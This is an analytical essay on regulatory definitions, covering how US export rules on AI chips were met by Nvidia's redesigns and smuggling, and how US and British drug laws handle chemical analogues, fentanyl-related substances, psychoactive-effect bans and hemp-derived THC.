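- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

The density figure was meant to stop firms from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If Nvidia had divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below the threshold of 4,800. But each would still have had a density of about 6, so all three would have been controlled. This was a sensible answer to the clustering problem that had undermined MTOPS, although a buyer could still link large numbers of even weaker chips.

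The table applies both tests to three Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications and published die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

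The new rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with it. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400. The chip would have been controlled if its TPP had been above 2,400, because its density is well over 1.6.

The H20 also had to stay below a density of 3.2. Nvidia achieved this by using the H100's large die with much of the computing circuitry switched off, because idle silicon still counts towards the area. On any die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have exceeded the limit. Nvidia also reduced the TPP of its best gaming card, the RTX 4090, to about 4,700, because cards not meant for data centres were controlled only from 4,800.

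The rule forced Nvidia to limit the H20 to only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But neither formula includes memory. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip must read much of the model's stored data, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This made it very good for running models, though it was mediocre for training them. Running models became more important from late 2024, when developers began selling models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

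In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chipmakers about redesigning products to fall just under a limit. If such a chip let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her department left the H20 uncontrolled for the rest of her term.

### The H20 letter and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders. According to Nvidia's disclosure, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. This similarity clause was fairly precise because it named the properties to compare. It let the government restrict chips that the existing performance formulas had missed, without changing the formulas.

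The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

That December President Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory. Its TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20, which his administration had restricted as too powerful eight months earlier.

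The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, officials review licence applications to export such chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that they will deny them. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application, and the buyer to screen anyone who will use them remotely.

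The H200 still exceeded the 2023 limits several times over, but officials became willing to license it. BIS did not change the definition of a controlled chip.

But Chinese buyers have not gotten a steady supply. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

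### Nvidia's case

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. He says China has enough engineers and electricity to build its own AI industry, and that banning American chips gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market. In his view, those firms then earn the money to improve, and Chinese programmers stop writing software for American hardware. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%.

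The US government argues that computing power is the resource China finds hardest to replace, and that the Chinese military will benefit from whatever Chinese AI companies can do. In 2023, BIS justified the new limits by saying that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H20 counts against Nvidia's argument, because it suggests that China will favour its own chips even when American ones are on sale. But it could also be a result of the controls, since a buyer whose supply has been cut off before has good reason to find other suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in the version introduced in April, would require the Commerce Department to assess whether China would "cease or reduce its efforts" to make such chips if it could buy American ones.

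Nvidia has a stronger complaint about predictability. It designed three products to meet published limits, and the government then restricted each one. Chips take years to develop, and a firm can't plan one around a limit that officials may change as soon as the chip succeeds. But Nvidia's problem comes partly from designing so close to the limits. A chip with half the H20's performance would have been safer from new restrictions, though less attractive to buyers.

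### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried once to control AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, limited chip sales to most of the world and added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private.

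BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and private models weaker than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without officials having to revise it. This was a clever way to deal with drift, but it was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the diffusion rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting in the same document that created the remote-access control that the rule "has never been enforced".

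### Smuggling and remote access

A better definition of an advanced chip would have stopped the A800 and the H20, but it would not have stopped the smuggling of chips that the law already covers.

Nvidia denied for years that smugglers were taking its best products to China. On 3 December 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

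Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China. According to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

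Huang said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. The strength of that defence depends partly on what Nvidia knew, as it does under the end-use controls. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits.

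BIS's rule of November 2026 also deals with diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. This power should help when smugglers change routes, if officials use it promptly. That November, the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the department may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China.

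Remote access, the rule's main target, differed from the earlier problems because no one had to redesign or smuggle a chip. Officials had defined the chips well enough but had not covered their remote use.

### The defence bill

Congress is now close to writing chip thresholds into a statute. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act, Faisal reports, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who needed to approve, did so on 3 December 2026. The bills are the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chip-making equipment. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

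The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act shows that its drafters had studied Nvidia's redesigns. It would require a licence to send China any data-centre chip that meets one of the 2023 tests, and it adds tests for memory speed, link speed and the two combined. The memory test starts at 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20's memory is almost three times as fast.

The bill would require officials to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, generally those with a TPP of 21,000 or more. With that limit alone, Nvidia would have a reason to build a Blackwell chip that scores 20,900. The bill would remove most of the reward for such redesigns by applying the much lower limits of 2023 to any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026. The H200 could still get a licence because it is an older product, but a new chip with the same score could not.

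The bill also has a similarity clause, covering products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those already on the control list. It would probably cover a chip with a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, but how much further it would extend is unclear. A manufacturer could reasonably wonder about a chip with 2,200 or 2,000, and could no longer rely on the exact numbers elsewhere in the definition to know what it may sell. The drafters limited this uncertainty by excluding chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, although that exclusion gives firms a reason to sell powerful chips as gaming cards.

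The April text set no end date for the ban on the most powerful chips, but the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes a later version in which the ban lasts 18 months. The April text also let BIS update the technical limits only slowly, while Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about once a year. BIS could not change the limits until two years after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a national AI strategy, and then only with a majority vote of an interagency committee and 30 days' consultation with Congress.

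## Does the US ban on drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones work?

The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the phrase "substantially similar," and a chipmaker unsure how far it extends could look to drug law. Congress used the same phrase in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Analogue Act), and courts have applied it to new chemicals since.

### What the Act covers

Federal drug law works mainly from five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, for dangerous drugs with no accepted medical use, carries the heaviest penalties. Underground chemists learned to change a few atoms in a listed drug and sell the result, which had much the same effect but was on no list. Judge Babcock's opinion in *United States v. Forbes* (1992) cites a 1985 Senate committee report that the authorities were one step behind these chemists.

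The Analogue Act tells courts to treat an "analogue" of a listed drug as if it were on Schedule I, to the extent that it is intended for human consumption. The definition of an analogue has three parts:

- The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
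- The person selling or holding it claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The statute has an "or" before the third part and no conjunction between the first two, so, read literally, it requires a substance to meet only one of the three. Babcock pointed out that concentrated caffeine would then be an illegal drug, and so would powdered sugar if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. The House of Representatives' bill had an "and" after the first part, but Congress dropped it from the final text without explanation.

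Most courts now require a drug to have a similar structure and either a similar effect or a claim of one. Prosecutors have repeatedly conceded the point, so the Supreme Court has never had to decide it. In 2018 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, still called the wording "arguably unclear".

Requiring a similar structure keeps coffee legal, but it also means the Act covers variations on a listed drug much better than new drugs that produce a similar high with a different kind of molecule. JWH-018, for example, is a synthetic drug that affects people much as marijuana does. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has said that its structure is unrelated to that of marijuana's active ingredient, as Neil Gorsuch noted in *United States v. Makkar* (2015), before he joined the Supreme Court. Shops and petrol stations sold JWH-018 openly, in smokable herbal mixtures known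 as spice, until the government put it on Schedule I in March 2011.

### The AET case

An early prosecution failed because the government's own chemists disagreed. In *Forbes*, prosecutors in Colorado charged several people with distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), alleging that its structure resembled those of two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. The drug company Upjohn had introduced AET as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn it a few years later because it harmed some patients. AET was unscheduled, and anyone could still buy it from a chemical supplier, as the defendants allegedly had.

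Frank Sapienza, a DEA chemist, testified that AET, DMT and DET all belong to the tryptamine family and produce some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Roger Ely, another DEA chemist, compared their amine groups instead. The nitrogen atom in that group is attached to one carbon group in AET and to three in DMT and DET, so Ely concluded that AET's structure was not substantially similar to theirs. Two pharmacologists called by the defence agreed with him. Sapienza accepted that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to compare structures.

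The defendants also had an unusually good claim that nobody had warned them. Federal prosecutors had declined to charge Forbes over AET in 1990 because of this disagreement among government chemists, and Forbes had obtained the DEA report documenting that decision and the reason for it. Babcock dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the Act was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET. He added that Congress had targeted chemists who alter banned molecules, whereas these defendants had allegedly resold an old medicine.

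Few judges have followed him. Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano told the Supreme Court in their 2024 *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that appeals courts had "uniformly rejected" vagueness challenges to the Act. For example, in *United States v. Roberts*, a much easier case than AET, the Second Circuit reinstated charges over a chemical that differs from the listed drug GHB by only two atoms and turns into GHB in the body.

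The government dealt with AET by listing it. In a notice the year after *Forbes*, the DEA described the drug as structurally similar to DMT and DET, as Sapienza had. In *United States v. Klecker* (E.D. Va. 2002), prosecutors used AET as the listed drug to which they compared another chemical, AMT. Each new listing extends the Act's reach a little, because a chemical that is not clearly similar to DMT may be clearly similar to AET.

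### What a seller must know

Babcock's ruling rested partly on his view that a seller could break the Analogue Act without knowing that the drug resembled a listed one. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *McFadden v. United States* (2015).

In 2011 police in Charlottesville, Virginia, investigated a video shop that sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. A jury convicted the shop's supplier, Stephen McFadden, on nine counts. The judge had required jurors to find that McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to a listed drug's and intended people to consume it, but not that he knew anything about its structure or legal status.

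The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the drug was a controlled substance. They can do this by showing either that he knew federal drug law covered it, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent McFadden's case back to the appeals court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict.

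Five months later, *Makkar* showed how much the new requirement could matter. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in a small Oklahoma town. When state police asked about the incense on their shelves, the two men offered to let officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came back, but federal prosecutors still charged them.

As far as the appeals court could tell, the prosecutors had no evidence that either man knew anything about the incense's chemistry. Instead, they persuaded the trial judge to let jurors infer that the men knew its structure resembled that of JWH-018 if they knew it affected people as marijuana does. Gorsuch called this a logical fallacy, since drugs with similar effects can have very different structures, as aspirin and Tylenol do. His court overturned the convictions and also faulted the trial judge for keeping the offer of testing from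 the jury.

Gorsuch doubted that the knowledge requirement would be enough to save the Act. Its structure reminded him of the catch-all in the Armed Career Criminal Act, which the Supreme Court had struck down that June. He also thought it an "open question" what counts as a substantially similar chemical structure.

His doubt was reasonable, because the requirement protects shopkeepers who don't know what they are selling but does little for a manufacturer who knows which molecule is in the packet and wants to find out whether it is legal.

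### "Not for human consumption"

Because the Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, sellers began to deny that intention on the packet. McFadden often labelled his bath salts "not for human consumption". Other labels listed several controlled substances and said the product contained neither them nor their "analogues", a word taken from the Act.

Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie built a company around the denial. Their firm, Zencense, had about 140 employees by mid-2012 and sold spice as "potpourri". Staff had to call varieties such as blueberry and chocolate "aromas", and a former employee testified that anyone who referred to taste would have been fired. Under the sales script, callers were to ask whether a shop sold pipes and give up on shops that didn't. Zencense charged retailers around $7.50 a gram, more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri, according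 to Judge Collins (2023) in *United States v. Galecki*.

This form of evasion is easy, since it requires a new label but no new chemistry. In court, the labels became part of the case against Galecki and Ritchie, because under *McFadden* jurors can treat a defendant's attempts at concealment as evidence that he knew the drug was illegal. When a DEA agent told Ritchie that people smoked the product, he replied that he did not know what customers did with it and did not want to know. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge in drug cases, much as it does under the export controls, and the trial judge told the jury so.

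Prosecutors also won convictions for mail and wire fraud, but the appeals court reversed them because there was no evidence that the alleged misrepresentations had materially misled any buyer; the smoke shops seem to have known what they were buying.

The labels did make the government's work harder. To prove that the company meant people to smoke its potpourri, prosecutors used former employees, a sales script and the chief executive of a real potpourri company.

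### How a jury compares two molecules

Zencense, a Spice maker, changed its active ingredient as the law changed. Spice makers had already replaced JWH-018 with AM-2201 by the time the government listed JWH-018 in March 2011. Many of them switched to XLR-11 when they expected AM-2201 to be listed too. A Zencense saleswoman testified that the company knew it was "just staying one step ahead of legality".

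Federal agents raided the company's Nevada warehouse in July 2012, almost ten months before the government listed XLR-11. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018. The two molecules share an acylindole core. XLR-11 has a fluorine atom on its tail where JWH-018 has hydrogen, and a ring of three carbon atoms with four branches where JWH-018 has a larger pair of fused rings.

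In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendants' lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow, describe the chemists' trial testimony about these differences. Gregory Endres, the prosecution's expert, thought them too minor to matter. But he agreed that science has no standard definition of "substantially similar", that he had used his own criteria, and that chemists who disagreed with him were being reasonable. Gregory Dudley, for the defence, also considered the judgment subjective, but testified that the consensus among scientists was that the two structures were not substantially similar.

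The defence then called Arthur Berrier, a former DEA chemist who had told the agency the same thing while he worked there. The prosecution responded by calling a current DEA chemist, Daniel Willenbring, who thought XLR-11 was an analogue but disagreed with Endres about which properties to compare.

In closing, the prosecutor told jurors that they, not the chemists, should decide the chemistry. The judge gave them little help, saying that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning. The jurors convicted Galecki and Ritchie over XLR-11 but acquitted them over AM-2201.

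| Drug | Difference from JWH-018 | Date listed | Verdict on Galecki and Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-2201 | Fluorine atom on the tail | July 2012 | Not guilty |
| XLR-11 | Fluorine atom on the tail and a different ring group | May 2013 | Guilty |

This is the opposite of what the drugs' structures alone would suggest, because AM-2201 is much closer to JWH-018. Jurors do not give reasons, and they may have been less sure of what the two men knew about AM-2201. But a manufacturer could hardly have predicted the result by comparing molecular diagrams.

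Juries elsewhere also reached different verdicts on XLR-11. The Ninth Circuit (2020) recounts that one convicted a defendant named Way over the same drug under another name. In Texas, a jury acquitted a retailer called the Gas Pipe and its owners of every Analogue Act charge, although they had sold Zencense's products. The verdicts may be consistent, since a retailer can know less than a manufacturer, but they did not settle whether XLR-11 was an analogue.

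The judge expressed concern that a seller may not know a drug is illegal until the jury decides, then sentenced Galecki and Ritchie to 20 years each, the mandatory minimum for running a continuing criminal enterprise. In December 2023 the appeals court upheld the drug convictions. Collins wrote that prosecutors can prove similar structure by showing that two drugs share a significant core and that the remaining differences do not materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. A small alteration can sometimes make a drug stop working, but those in XLR-11 had made it stay in the body longer.

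This test sensibly separates important chemical differences from trivial ones, but it uses a drug's effect to help judge its structure, although the Act treats effect and structure as separate requirements. Felman and colleagues objected that the shared core is one of the most common building blocks in medicinal chemistry, so almost any drug with the right effect would pass. They overstated the problem somewhat, because they were describing a plain indole and Endres had identified a more specific acylindole. Still, the test makes the structural requirement weaker than Congress apparently intended.

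The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 12 November 2024 (*Order List*, 2024). By then Galecki was out of prison, and Ritchie was free pending the appeal after serving more than seven years. The appeals court had sent the case back for new sentences because it had reversed the fraud convictions.

### Punishment without much warning

In the Act's favour, it let prosecutors convict Galecki and Ritchie, the owners of a large spice company, for selling the drug XLR-11 in 2012, before the government had listed it. With a list alone, those sales would not have been a drug offence.

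The government's lawyers, Prelogar and colleagues, deny that this is unfair. They point out that many criminal laws depend on questions of degree and that juries often have to choose between experts, for example over DNA evidence. They also cite the American Chemical Society, which assured Congress in 1985 that "substantially similar" chemical structure was a meaningful term to scientists. But a group of independent scientists later tried to agree on a method for identifying analogues and disbanded without one, according to a forensic chemist's report attached to the defendants' petition.

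The government's better argument is a principle from an older Supreme Court case, that a person who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. The principle fits Zencense, which kept secret storage units so it could keep selling after a seizure, but not Makkar and Sehgal, who offered their incense to the police for testing.

Even a cautious manufacturer would find it hard to learn reliably in advance whether a substance counts as an analogue. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the government does not publish the substances it regards as analogues, according to the petition. Private advice may not help either. Galecki and Ritchie wanted to call as witnesses a lawyer and a chemist who, they said, had advised them that XLR-11 was not an analogue. The advisers would have refused to testify for fear of incriminating themselves,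 and the government declined to give them immunity.

A verdict does not settle a drug's status for the next defendant, and appeals take so long that the ruling may no longer matter. More than twelve years passed between the Nevada raid and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case. One of the government's arguments for refusing was that XLR-11 had by then been on Schedule I for over a decade, and few future cases would depend on whether it was an analogue.

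The Act seems to have been better at punishing manufacturers than at keeping new drugs off the market. After JWH-018 was put on Schedule I, AM-2201, which differs from it by a single atom, became spice makers' standard ingredient for more than a year. They began to abandon it only when they expected the government to list it by name. If they had feared the Act, they would probably have avoided AM-2201 as soon as JWH-018 was listed.

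## Do drug bans based on chemical class or effect work better?

Under the Analogue Act, a chemist who alters a listed drug cannot know in advance whether a jury will find the new molecule "substantially similar". Some legislators have tried to remove that doubt by defining a banned family of molecules so exactly that a chemist can check any structure against the definition. Others have tried to do so by banning any substance that has a certain effect on the brain, regardless of its structure.

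### Defining a family of molecules

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller roughly 50 times as strong as heroin. Its molecule has a piperidine ring at the centre, made of five carbon atoms and a nitrogen. A phenethyl group, a short chain ending in another ring, is attached to one side. On the other side, a second nitrogen atom is attached to an aniline ring and a propionyl group, one of a large family of fragments called acyl groups. Chemists can alter any of these parts and often get a drug that works much like fentanyl.

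In February 2018 the DEA put all "fentanyl-related substances" on Schedule I by a temporary order, and Congress made the control permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act. It covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes:

- replacing the ring at the end of the phenethyl group with any other single ring
- attaching certain small groups, such as a halogen atom, to the phenethyl group
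- attaching certain small groups to the piperidine ring
- replacing the aniline ring with any single aromatic ring, with or without attachments
- replacing the propionyl group with another acyl group

A Federal Register notice (2021) gives the chemical names of ten drugs in the class. Phenyl fentanyl has a different acyl group from fentanyl. Para-methylfentanyl has an extra methyl group on the aniline ring. Ortho-methyl methoxyacetylfentanyl has both kinds of change. All ten were already illegal under the 2018 order when DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021) added them to Schedule I by name.

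The HALT Act lets the attorney general publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance missing from the list is still illegal if it fits the description. Prosecutors don't have to show that the substance is strong or that anyone meant to consume it, so a label reading "not for human consumption" no longer helps the seller. They must still prove that the defendant knew it was a controlled drug.

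China, where laboratories had been making most of the new fentanyls, adopted its own class control in May 2019. Its definition is similar but wider, covering molecules with almost any group in place of the phenethyl group.

### What happened to the fentanyls

Designers largely stopped producing new fentanyls. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with substances covered by the American class ban had fallen by almost 90%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. The European Union's drug monitoring agency had been recording several new fentanyls a year, but it recorded hardly any after China's control took effect.

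This is a much better result than the Analogue Act achieved with spice, though the wording was not the only cause. The DEA was also listing popular fentanyls one at a time in those years, and Mexican gangs were taking over the American supply, making ordinary fentanyl from Chinese ingredients. Because the gangs were smuggling an illegal drug anyway, they gained little by inventing a legal one. Chinese exporters, however, could sell a new fentanyl openly until China banned it, so the Chinese control probably did more than the American one to discourage invention.

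The class bans did not reduce deaths. Deaths in the United States involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, and border officers seized roughly ten times as much fentanyl in 2023 as in 2019. Fentanyl itself had been a controlled drug for decades, so a better definition of related chemicals could not have prevented most of these deaths. Para-fluorofentanyl spread widely in the illegal supply from 2020, even though the government had listed it by name in the 1980s.

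The DEA predicted in *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration Emergency Schedules All Illicit Fentanyls* (2018) that its emergency order would make traffickers easier to prosecute. Federal prosecutors relied on the order in only a handful of cases in its first years. This does not necessarily count against the order, since a ban that deters people from making a drug leaves few of them to prosecute.

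The temporary order was due to expire in February 2020. Congress extended it to May 2021 and then several more times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. At each deadline, a disagreement over sentencing or research could have ended the ban.

### Nitazenes

A chemist can avoid a class ban by choosing a molecule from another class. Nitazenes are opioids that the Swiss drug company Ciba developed in the 1950s and never brought to market. They act on the same receptor in the brain as fentanyl, and some are stronger, but they have a different core, a benzimidazole. No combination of the five changes in the HALT Act turns fentanyl into a nitazene.

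Laboratories began to identify a nitazene called isotonitazene in street drugs in 2019, the year China imposed its fentanyl control. Nitazenes made up six of the seven new opioids that the European agency recorded in 2023 and all seven in 2024. The timing suggests that manufacturers evaded the control by searching old research papers for drugs their governments had not banned. In the United States, where ordinary fentanyl remained plentiful, nitazenes have caused a much smaller share of deaths.

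Governments then did the same for nitazenes, with Britain introducing a class definition in January 2025 and China that July. By then chemists had another family available, the orphines. The first widely sold orphine, brorphine, had appeared around the same time as isotonitazene.

The vaguer Analogue Act handles isotonitazene better than the class definition of fentanyls does. Isotonitazene differs by only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms from etonitazene, which has been on Schedule I for decades. A prosecutor could therefore argue with some confidence that isotonitazene was an analogue before the DEA listed it in 2020. A class definition gives certainty about one family of drugs, and it works best alongside a looser rule that can cover the next family.

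### Banning the effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effect rather than their chemistry. A substance is psychoactive if it affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". The Act makes it a crime to produce, import or supply such a substance for people to consume for that effect, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession is legal outside prisons.

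That definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, food and medicines, as well as drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. The drafters still needed a list, but of exemptions instead of banned drugs. If they left out a harmless product, it would become illegal to sell, whereas the risk with a list of banned drugs is that a dangerous one stays legal. Before the Act passed, church representatives worried that it might cover incense.

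The definition also raised a problem of proof. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's scientific advisers, warned in 2015 that nobody can prove for certain that a substance is psychoactive without giving it to people. The Home Office chose laboratory tests of whether a substance acts on the same receptors as known drugs. An expert witness can explain such a test more easily than a general resemblance between two molecules, but the test will work less well for a drug that acts in a new way.

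The first serious dispute concerned poppers, alkyl nitrite liquids whose vapour gives a brief rush. Some gay men use them during sex, and Crispin Blunt, a Conservative MP, told the House of Commons in January 2016 that he was one of them. Ministers refused to add an exemption. Two months later the advisory council concluded that the Act did not cover poppers, because they relax blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The government accepted this reading. But in 2018 the Court of Appeal indicated, in a case about another substance, that an indirect effect could be enough, which put the legality of poppers in doubt again.

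That other substance was nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which people inhale from balloons. Doctors use it as an anaesthetic, and two trials collapsed in August 2017 over the argument that this made it an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in October, reasoning that canisters sold for a party are not medicinal products. The ruling seems right, but prosecutors still had to show that a seller knew or disregarded what the buyer wanted the gas for, because it also has ordinary uses, such as whipping cream. In November 2023 ministers put nitrous oxide under the Misuse of Drugs Act, against their advisers' recommendation, which also made it a crime to possess the gas for its effect.

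### What the British and Irish bans did

In its November 2018 review of the Act, the Home Office found that open sale had almost ended and that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. In the national crime survey for England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 0.7% before the Act to 0.4% after it, and from 2.6% to 1.2% among people aged 16 to 24.

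The evidence on deaths was weaker. Deaths in England and Wales involving new psychoactive substances halved from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, the latest year for which the reviewers had data, but rose to 125 in 2018. In Scotland, such deaths had risen even in 2017, largely because of counterfeit sedatives.

Street dealers took over much of the trade from the shops. Synthetic cannabinoids remained common among homeless people and prisoners, and the reviewers could not rule out that some users had switched to older illegal drugs. They also could not isolate the Act's effect, because in December 2016, seven months after it took effect, ministers put many synthetic cannabinoids under the stricter Misuse of Drugs Act.

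Ireland had passed a similar law in 2010, with a somewhat stricter test: the drug must cause a "significant" change in such things as mood or behaviour. Around a hundred "head shops" had been selling the drugs, and nearly all closed within months. The share of the population who had used the drugs in the past year fell from 3.5% in 2010–11 to 0.8% in 2014–15. Irish police brought very few successful prosecutions in the first five years and complained that the psychoactive effect was hard to prove.

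The shops therefore closed with little involvement from the courts. A shop has an address, a landlord and stock that police can seize, and its owner usually wants to obey the law if the law is clear. The effect definition left owners with no argument that their products were legal, whereas American sellers of spice could hope that their latest ingredient was different enough to fall outside the ban. The wording mattered much less for street dealers, who were already prepared to break the law.

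Nitazenes show the same limit. The 2016 Act covered each one from the day it reached Britain, because nitazenes depress the central nervous system. They spread anyway, and the National Crime Agency linked them to more than 300 deaths in the United Kingdom in 2024. When ministers brought them under the Misuse of Drugs Act, this mainly added heavier penalties and a possession offence.

### Research on drugs nobody has tested

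Scientists have objected to both kinds of ban because broad wording covers substances that nobody has studied. Class definitions are especially likely to include useful substances, because a small change to an opioid can produce a drug that blocks opioids. Naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, is chemically similar to the painkiller oxymorphone. Opponents of the HALT Act cited federal tests of a few dozen fentanyl-related substances, in which several seemed inactive and at least one resembled naloxone.

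Schedule I allows research but requires a special registration, secure storage and inspections. Critics object that chemists will study something else rather than meet these requirements for a molecule that may be useless.

Congress responded by relaxing the research rules for all of Schedule I in the same statute, and Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) describes these reforms as significant. A researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II registration can begin work on a new substance 30 days after notifying the government. For researchers without a registration, officials have 45 days to grant one or start proceedings to refuse it. If a substance that a registered scientist is already studying is added to Schedule I, the scientist can continue while an application is pending.

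This is a good reply for most university laboratories, but the quick route covers only research that three federal departments conduct or fund and studies of a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for human trials. It doesn't cover a company screening untested molecules with its own money.

The British Act exempts approved scientific research. A class definition of synthetic cannabinoids in the country's older law caused more trouble because it turned out to cover some medicines and many ordinary laboratory compounds. Ministers narrowed the definition in 2019.

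### American hemp law

Hemp and marijuana are the same species of plant, and for decades US law mostly treated them alike. A 2018 farm bill legalised hemp, defining it as the plant and "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers" and similar products, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. Cannabinoids are the plant's characteristic chemicals, and delta-9 THC is the main one that makes people high.

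The definition's catch-all described what was legal, and its only limit was a threshold on a single molecule. Manufacturers found they could treat CBD, a non-intoxicating cannabinoid from hemp, with acid to make delta-8 THC, which has the same atoms as the restricted molecule but one bond in a different place, and also makes people high. Others sold flower rich in THCA, an acid that turns into THC when someone lights the flower.

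The threshold was weak even for delta-9 THC, because legislators wrote it for plants. A 4-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC and stay within the 0.3% limit, and many people would feel the effects of 6 milligrams.

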